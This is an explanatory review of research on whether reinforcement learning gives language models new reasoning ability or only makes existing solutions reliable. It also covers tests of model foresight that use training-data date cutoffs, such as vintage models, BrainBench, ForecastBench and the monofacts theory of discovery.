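A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will usually seem unable to solve it if given only one, but will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256.

### The finding that started the debate

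Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models often caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

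A hypothetical test of two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. The base model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. Training has made the model reliable on the first problem but removed the variety that let it occasionally solve the second.

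Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and tested the original and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
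| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

In the best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it could then solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. This result is compatible with the measurements by Yue and colleagues, but suggests that their conclusion may hold only for shorter training.

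### Evidence that training reveals ability

If training only reveals what a model can already do, it should change little inside the network. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They used the same dictionary for the base model and every saved stage of training, so each feature kept its meaning throughout.

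In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change occurred in about ten features, mainly near the network's output. Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. It weakened some features that respond to units and the things a problem is about. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's hidden state, without training it.

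| Version of the model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say this recovers around 80% of the gain from training, although in these figures the adjusted base model scores slightly higher than the trained one. Either way, most of the gain came from putting answers where the grading program checked for them, and the number of correct answers, regardless of format, barely rose.

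They also looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. In this comparison, the base model always chose its most probable token. When they let it sample instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

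The base model could solve all 29 of these problems, but they were not a hard test. On average, it solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts. The debate is mostly about problems that the base model solves once in thousands of attempts, or never.

Other results from the same study fit less well with the view that training only reveals ability. After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%. The researchers also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 24%, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The features stayed active while the trained model worked through a problem but faded in the base model.

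Putting worked examples in a base model's prompt improved its accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning did on school mathematics, but much less on harder problems. On school mathematics, the examples raised accuracy from 40% to 75%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 76% without examples. On MATH-500, the harder set, the examples raised accuracy from 36% to 45%, while the trained model reached 61%.

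### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues traced the gain to particular tokens. At each step, they compared the base model's most probable token with the trained model's. Where the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token, and the base model generated the rest. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination answered 18.4% of the AIME problems correctly on the first attempt. The base model alone answered 10.0% correctly in this run and the trained model 19.3%, so replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered about nine-tenths of the gain.

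Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", a cue like the "Okay" in the earlier experiment on base models, recovered 35% of the gain. The later token choices contributed more, but only when they were the right ones. With the same opening, using the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models disagreed recovered only 14.7%.

A few of the trained model's choices look like second thoughts, although words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up less than 3% of the substitutions in the successful answers the researchers examined. In one of these answers, the base model had added up a total, the trained model inserted "Wait", and a check for double counting followed. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, presumably because this interrupted reasoning that was going well. Training may have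 improved the model's judgment of when to check its work, beyond making it write certain words.

If reinforcement learning only made already likely answers more likely, a simple change to the sampling method should have a similar effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this by approximately raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. These results count against the simplest version of the claim, but they aren't conclusive, because the method worked poorly on long answers and more of them ended without a result.

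The 4% amounts to about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one affects what the base model writes next, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the base model could almost solve these problems already. The combined answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. However, about three-quarters of the substitutions in a set of successful answers only changed ordinary wording, and the study doesn't show which of the others were necessary.

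With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Its lead over the trained model is better established and suggests that some of what a model learns in training helps with more problems than its own pass@256 indicates. The trained model's answers had become much less varied, with 3.2 different openings in 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that this loss of variety caused the difference, or that training created solutions the base model could not have produced.

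### Evidence that training builds new methods

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure whether a solution was absent before reinforcement learning or just rare. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided much of this uncertainty by designing an artificial language and controlling all of the model's training data. Rules in this language replace one letter with a string of letters, or a string with a letter. For example, the rules might allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". A solver can then reduce "bae" to "bc", and "bc" to "a".

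They pretrained a small network from scratch on long chains of such replacements, each using a single rule. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to one target letter. The reward depended only on whether the answer had the right format and ended with the target, not on whether each step followed the rules. The model could write at most 256 tokens. At the first level of difficulty, the shortest solution by single steps fitted within this limit. Each further level needed one more step, so a model could solve the harder problems only by finding a shortcut.

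At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by the pretrained model in 1,024 attempts | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts, although its training problems had come only from the first three. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could see how it solved them. The model had learned to combine two rules to reduce "bae" to "a" in one step, and to apply separate rules to different parts of a string at once. It hadn't seen such steps in pretraining. Combined steps began to appear more often after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

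Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model to reproduce its own successful attempts, did not work as well. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because a lucky attempt can reach the right letter through a step that breaks the rules, and the model learns to copy that step too. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and such a step appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures, while rejection fine-tuning still copies it from the one success.

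The shortcuts also depended on the model having seen many reductions in a row during pretraining, as in a real solution. Far fewer shortcuts emerged when pretraining included a similar number of reductions but scattered them among other steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies ingredients that reinforcement learning combines into methods.

They then gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, simplifying logical circuits within a token limit. They gave the logical operations unfamiliar names to hide their meaning, and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved problems that were too long for this step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four rising levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had neither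 seen demonstrated nor needed in training. Disguising the operations makes it less likely that the model was recalling logic from pretraining, but doesn't rule it out.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add methods a model did not have in practice. But a shortcut made from two known rules is recombination, since a person who knew the rules could find it in moments. The problems were also hard largely because of the token limit. With more tokens, the original model might have solved some of them one step at a time, so training may have added a shorter route to answers the model could already reach.

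The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a model from step 460 of its training, and Du and colleagues' main run lasted 600 steps. In the artificial language, the shortcuts took thousands of steps. Steps are not equivalent across experiments, but ProRL and the longer run by Du and colleagues also suggest that the amount of training matters.

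### Can the base model's parts predict the gain?

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning adds ability depends on what the base model can already do. She proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces complete solutions, which is close to coverage, and how well it performs each part of a solution separately. If both are high, reinforcement learning should make the model produce those solutions more reliably. If the model can perform the parts but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning has to teach it to do so. If it can't perform the parts, it needs other training first.

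She tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. A program checked every step, so a model couldn't get credit for guessing the final answer.

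Qu gave three small models different amounts of practice before reinforcement learning. The table includes two of them.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | One attempt, before → after | 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B: each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: the same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: the same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
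| Gemma-3-1B: each operation separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

All three models performed each operation almost perfectly after practising them separately, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples combining the operations were enough for Qwen3-1.7B to start learning from reinforcement learning. When it already solved most problems, further training mainly raised its one-attempt score, as expected from Yue and colleagues' account.

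Gemma was the exception. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, but afterward it solved about half of them. Qu found that it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before the training. Those successes were enough to teach it a procedure that worked on many new problems.

The measurements predicted results only moderately well. Measured coverage on the test problems did not predict Gemma's improvement at all. Measuring the parts separately was also misleading. Models that had seen the second operation only in 300 combined examples scored close to zero when asked to perform it by itself, yet reinforcement learning raised their scores on combined problems from almost nothing to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that she hasn't shown that measuring the parts works better than measuring complete solutions.

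### Help on problems the model never solves

If a model gets no rewards on its hardest problems, a developer can supply a few solutions. Cai and colleagues did this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems and continued training with GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times, choosing new problems each time.

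Across the five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. With a few dozen solutions per round, the models could solve more problems within the same number of attempts, contrary to the argument for a fixed boundary.

But the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions, in which case the student hasn't gone beyond its supervisor. Cai and colleagues compare the base models, ordinary reinforcement learning and their full method, so their results don't separate the effect of those solutions from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

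The measurements are also somewhat puzzling. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported percentages imply that the base model left 53 test problems unsolved, but a separate count in the paper is 86. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts per problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 68% across four years of AIME for a base model of the same family and size. Different prompts or limits on answer length could explain this gap. If so, the models may have partly learned how to finish an answer under the test's conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning also tripled Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 problems, which would be less surprising if the model had at first failed for these reasons.

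### What a success in 256 attempts shows

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. It would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024 (second row of the first table). A model that can rule out most of the thousand numbers would do better. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts at a problem, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. More varied answers give a model more chances to guess correctly, so guessing may have helped the base model catch up with the trained one.

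A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as in the rule-breaking solutions in the artificial language. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in a sample of their base models' successes, and Qu recommends doing the same. Cai and colleagues cite work by Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning looks better when the score takes the reasoning into account. This makes sense, because discarding lucky answers should lower a base model's score more than a trained model's.

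Even when guessing is ruled out, it is unclear how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. A language model that samples from its full range of probabilities gives every possible text some chance, however small. If any chance counted as an ability, a base model could already write any proof, including ones nobody has found, and reinforcement learning could never add anything. But succeeding after enough tries doesn't show knowledge, since anyone can open a padlock with 1,000 combinations by trying them all.

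No number of failed attempts proves that a model has no chance of solving a problem. If a model fails 256 independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A model that fails a problem 256 times may therefore still solve it within a thousand attempts. The sampling method also matters, since many researchers exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which rules out some answers the model could otherwise produce.

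A rare success is more useful when someone can recognize it. If a program can check answers, a developer can find a one-in-a-thousand success by sampling about a thousand attempts. Without a checker, people can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones, so training that makes it the usual answer gives them something they did not have before. A solution that appears once in fifty attempts fits the idea of latent knowledge well, but one that appears once in a million, by a route the model can't repeat, does not.

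Reinforcement learning can therefore both reveal ability and add it. It makes fairly rare solutions reliable, and in the artificial tasks the models also learned to combine known steps into procedures they had never or almost never produced. Those procedures went beyond the demonstrations the models had seen, but none of these studies shows a model surpassing the best human expert or answering a question that people could not.

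### Small models and frontier models

All five of the 2026 studies used small models, with at most eight billion parameters. All the models were openly available except the network trained on the artificial language. The results may not carry over to the most capable current systems, whose developers can train for longer on many more kinds of problem. Larger models may also have higher coverage to begin with, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Du and colleagues found similar formatting changes in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of what caused the gains were inconclusive for the two larger ones. Qu lists larger models as future work.

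None of the five studies reports a comparable test of a frontier model. Such a test would require sampling the model from before reinforcement learning hundreds or thousands of times on each problem, and the developers of the leading closed models generally don't release that version. These models' results on open mathematical problems show what the finished systems can do, but not whether the ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

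## Tests whose answers could not have been in the training data

When a trained model answers an old question correctly, it may be repeating an answer from its training text. Researchers can rule this out by asking about something first written down after that text ends. Text that stops at the end of 1930 can't include the Turing machine, which Alan Turing published in 1936. If a model trained only on that text describes one, it has either recombined ideas already in print or extrapolated beyond them. The cutoff date can't show which, because that depends on how far the idea is from earlier published work.

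Other ways to check whether a model is retrieving an answer are less reliable. A search of the training text can miss a paraphrase of the answer, and the developers of most leading models don't publish that text. Asking a model to recite a test problem, as researchers did with MATH-500, detects only text the model has stored word for word.

Researchers can use dates in two ways to keep the answers out of the training data. They can train a new model only on old text and ask it about later events and discoveries. This gives them a century of known answers but, so far, only weak models. Or they can ask an existing model about events after its training text ends. Existing models are much more capable, but only a few months or years of answers are available.

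### How later text gets in

Both approaches fail if later text leaks into the training data. The best-documented leaks are in talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe as the largest "vintage" language model they know of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They chose that date because works from 1930 or earlier are out of copyright in the United States.

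Some documents in such a collection carry the wrong date, and some old books contain newer material. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from a 1960 edition. The developers built a filter that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

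A filter has to be extremely good to keep later text out of the training data. If it let through one token in a million, talkie would still have trained on 260,000 tokens of later text, about as much as two novels.

Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To turn talkie into a chatbot without modern transcripts, Levine and colleagues wrote training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

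The person asking the question can also leak the answer. Someone who knows how a scientific problem was solved tends to mention the relevant facts and leave out the hundreds that turned out not to matter.

### What talkie foresaw

The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising talkie found each one. If a model gives a text the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

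−log₂ P / (number of bytes in the text),

where one byte is roughly one letter. A lower number means that the model predicted the text better. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This mostly confirms that talkie lacks knowledge of the later period. It provides little evidence about foresight, because a description of the 1960s contains names and words that didn't exist in 1930, and even a model that had correctly predicted the general course of events would assign them low probability. A better test would compare true descriptions with false ones that use the same vocabulary.

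Talkie's answers to direct questions were poor forecasts. The Decoder reports that talkie predicted Europe would have a billion inhabitants in 2026 and steamships would cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time, so the steamship answer probably comes from older books in the collection. When asked about a second world war, talkie replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of lingering hatreds and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, but a well-read person in 1930 could have given the same warning.

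The answer about the war is odd, because this model has some leaked knowledge of that war. Leaked facts, like other latent knowledge, may not appear in answers to direct questions. Asking a vintage model a few questions about events after its training cutoff is therefore a poor way to check that it has no leaked knowledge.

### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Computer programming is a better test because nothing in print before 1931 described a modern programming language. Levine and colleagues gave several vintage models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems in Python. They included a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. They compared each vintage model with one of the same design trained on modern web text, which includes a lot of code.

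The vintage models did far worse, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. All their correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

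The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, and the model cannot have retrieved the program from its training text if that collection is clean. But the program is very similar to the example, and a model that made random small edits to the encoder might also have found it within 100 attempts. The prompt also supplied the knowledge of Python that the old text lacked, so the result shows that a model can use new information in its prompt, not that old text contains more than its writers knew.

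The researchers also built a "modern twin" for talkie, with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on modern web text. On average, the twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Bad transcription may explain part of the remaining gap. In a controlled experiment, training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So when talkie fails to anticipate a discovery, the cause could be the limits of prediction, the model's small size or transcription errors in its training text.

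A larger model would help separate these explanations. In April 2026 the developers hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and they estimated that enough old text exists to train one at the level of the original ChatGPT. No larger talkie seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### GPT-1900 and the problems of classical physics

Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla tried a similar test on a small scale with GPT-1900 (2026), a network of about 3.3 billion parameters trained mainly on text from before 1900.

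*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the training of one version. The model first learned from 22 billion tokens of general text and then from physics texts. Hla then used reinforcement learning, in which the model had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain experimental observations. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the spectrum of light that hot objects give off, both of which led physicists to quantum theory.

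This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test after 385 training steps, and the description lists a later version, v11, as the best. The score measures reasoning about a contradiction, which falls short of making a discovery. Explaining why classical physics fails is easier than proposing that light comes in packets whose energy depends on its frequency, and many physicists of the time recognized the problem without finding the solution.

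The test setup also makes the task easier for the model. Hla chose observations that are now famous for having overturned classical physics and presented them as contradictions. A physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other unexplained results, most of which had ordinary causes. Reinforcement learning is another possible leak, because a grader that uses modern physics to score answers passes on a little of that knowledge with every reward.

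According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard GPT-1900 base model, also 22 billion tokens, included some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 appears to start from that base. Hla has since trained a separate line of models on stricter data. A result from that line would be better evidence, especially if it came with the model's full answers, so that physicists could judge whether the answers contain the new idea or only the language of crisis.

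Hla has also released a model with a later cutoff. *GPT-1905* describes a network the same size as GPT-1900, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data covered Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Because the data included much of what Einstein used in 1905, deriving special relativity would be closer to recombining known ideas for this model than for GPT-1900.

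### Famous discoveries under other names

Instead of removing the history from the training data, researchers can hide it in the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model saw two competing explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory in the way the researchers were looking for. Three of the five cases came from history, and the researchers constructed the other two. In one of the historical cases, distant exploding stars look dimmer than expected, either because the expansion of the universe is accelerating or because grey dust blocks their light.

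The researchers presented each case in three versions: with its real names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics removed. They repeated each question 12 times and varied the order of the two explanations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Real names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
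| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. The result for relativity held after the renaming, but they point out that relativity's characteristic formula, the inverse square root of 1 − v², is recognizable whatever the surrounding symbols are called.

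The two constructed cases don't fit this explanation well. They appear in no history book, yet the model's accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% without the names. Ordinary words such as "mass" or "charge" carry meaning that helps a reader follow an argument, so renaming everything may make a problem harder to understand as well as harder to recognize. Part of the fall from 87% to 48% could therefore be unrelated to memory.

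The sixty trials also repeat the same five questions to one model, and five cases can't show how often language models recall an answer when they seem to judge. The model is far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the researchers make no claim beyond their cases. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust demonstrations in which a modern model "rediscovers" a famous theory.

The same paper also points to discoveries that would suit a vintage model better than the photoelectric effect. Physicists proposed the charm quark, the colour charge of quarks, complete families of particles and the Higgs particle because existing theory would have been inconsistent without them, and experiments confirmed these ideas years or decades later. The equations that led to these four predictions were already in print, so a model that has only text could work from them, whereas it has no way to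 weigh Rogers's fossil.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs true and false statements written in the same vocabulary, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, an increase in a brain area's activity might become a decrease. The model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better.

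The models averaged 81%, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists who rated their own expertise on a question highest answered it correctly 66% of the time. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods.

To check for memorization, the researchers compared how well a model predicted each abstract with how much standard file compression could shrink it. A memorized text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is much easier for the model to predict than its compressed size would suggest. The abstracts didn't show this pattern. However, this check detects only word-for-word memorization, and a model could still have learned a finding from a preprint or conference report that worded it differently.

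In a follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It performed roughly as well as the human experts. The date cutoff is stricter in this study because the researchers chose the training text themselves. The result also suggests that the task depends more on regularities in a field's findings than on abilities that only very large models have.

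BrainBench is among the clearest evidence that learning to predict text can give a model more accurate expectations than its human supervisors have, and even than typical specialists. But the average specialist is easier to beat than the best one, and many participants were judging work outside their own area. A person who rewrites a result may also leave small clues, such as a conclusion that follows less smoothly from the introduction. Finally, choosing between two results is much easier than proposing one, and Luo and colleagues' models did not have to propose an experiment or its result.

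Questions about future events are an even cleaner test, because nobody has written the answer anywhere at the time of the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). By extending the trend, it estimated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers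 have released many stronger models since then, so those scores can't show who is ahead in autumn 2026.

The median forecast of a group of superforecasters is hard to beat, because it pools the judgment of people who are already among the best. A model that beat it would pass the strong grade and probably the medium one. It would also have predicted things that no document stated, though many such forecasts only require combining recent news with how often similar events happened in the past.

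### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that to produce true statements it has never seen, a model needs training text with many facts that appear exactly once, which they call monofacts.

The idea comes from a way of estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. To see why, remove one of the 100 sightings at random and ask whether its species is missing from the other 99. It is missing only if that species appeared once, which happens in 20 cases out of 100. In general, if N documents state one fact each and N₁ of the facts appear only once, the estimated probability of the unseen facts is

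μ = N₁ / N.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. Their theorem concerns calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities are right on average within groups of statements they treat alike. If 20% of what people will state next is absent from the training text, such a model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

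Under those assumptions, no model could discover anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues change one of them. They divide all possible statements into three groups: those the training text contains or settles, a frontier of plausible candidates, and everything else. Given the training text, each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. A compound that fits the known patterns of chemistry might be on the frontier, while a random string of element symbols would not.

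The first result is an exchange rate between discoveries and falsehoods. Let γ be the average chance of being true among the frontier statements that the model produces, weighted by how likely it is to produce each one. Then

expected discoveries / expected frontier falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ).

| Average chance of being true (γ) | Discoveries per falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 for every 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 for every 1 |
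| 0.9 | 9 for every 1 |

This nearly restates the definition of γ, but it implies a tradeoff. A developer who wants fewer falsehoods can steer the model towards safer candidates, where γ is high, but existing evidence has nearly settled those already. Bolder candidates bring more errors. The rate counts only falsehoods on the frontier, so a model that also produces nonsense will do worse than this rate.

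### The ceiling and the floor

The other two results limit the total probability D that a model gives to discoveries. Let c be the model's calibration error, between 0 and 1, and let ρ be the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out terms that shrink with more data and with the rarity of truths outside the frontier,

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + c).

The upper limit on D takes three steps. Frontier statements are true with probability at most β, so D is at most β times the probability the model assigns to the frontier. Calibration keeps that probability within c of the true one. Since the whole frontier is unseen, its true probability can't exceed that of all unseen facts, which is about μ. The lower limit comes from reversing these steps and subtracting the share ρ that the model puts on statements outside the frontier.

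With invented values of 0.3 for μ, 0.05 for c, 0.2 for α, 0.6 for β and 0.5 for ρ, the upper limit is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and the lower limit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025, so between 2.5% and 21% of the model's statements would be discoveries. If the training text had no monofacts, the upper limit would be 3% and there would be no guaranteed minimum. With 10,000 documents and 95% confidence, the sampling terms widen the limits by adding about 3.5 percentage points to μ in the upper limit and subtracting about 5.4 from it in the lower one.

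These limits apply to each statement the model makes, so they don't limit what it can eventually find. As with the rare correct answers discussed earlier, more attempts help only if someone can recognize the successes. A γ of 0.1 is enough for a laboratory that can test 100 candidates, but not for a reader who can't check the model's answers.

The theorems count every true unseen statement as a discovery, whether it is a new law of physics or a shop's opening hours. The researchers concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet calculate the limits for a real field. The theory also requires the model's probabilities to match the world's, and later training can disturb that match.

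### Materials and DNA

The prediction that survives these difficulties is that, all else equal, training data with more monofacts should lead to more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested it with two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it.

In the first task, the prompt lists a material's chemical elements and some of its properties, and gives the positions of its atoms but not which element is at each position. The model has to name the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The two models' original training text ends in June and August 2024.

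A monofact in this task is a set of elements that occurs only once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, share the same set, hydrogen and oxygen. The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. Each model trained first on 10,000 examples with answers only, then on 4,000 with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the following shares of the test formulas.

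| Share of monofacts | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the atoms' positions in the prompt | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without them | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain is 6.5 percentage points in the first row and 6.7 in the second, mostly in the upper half of the range. The model found a fifth of the formulas even when trained with no monofacts, so monofacts add to an ability that depends mostly on something else.

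In the second task, the model sees a stretch of 200 DNA bases and has to find the single change that would alter its activity in three kinds of human cell by stated amounts. There are 600 ways to replace one base, and more ways to insert some, so 16 different random replacements would include the right change less than 3% of the time. Here a monofact is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The researchers report that success again rose steadily with the share of monofacts, for both models, after both stages of training, and with either one attempt or 16.

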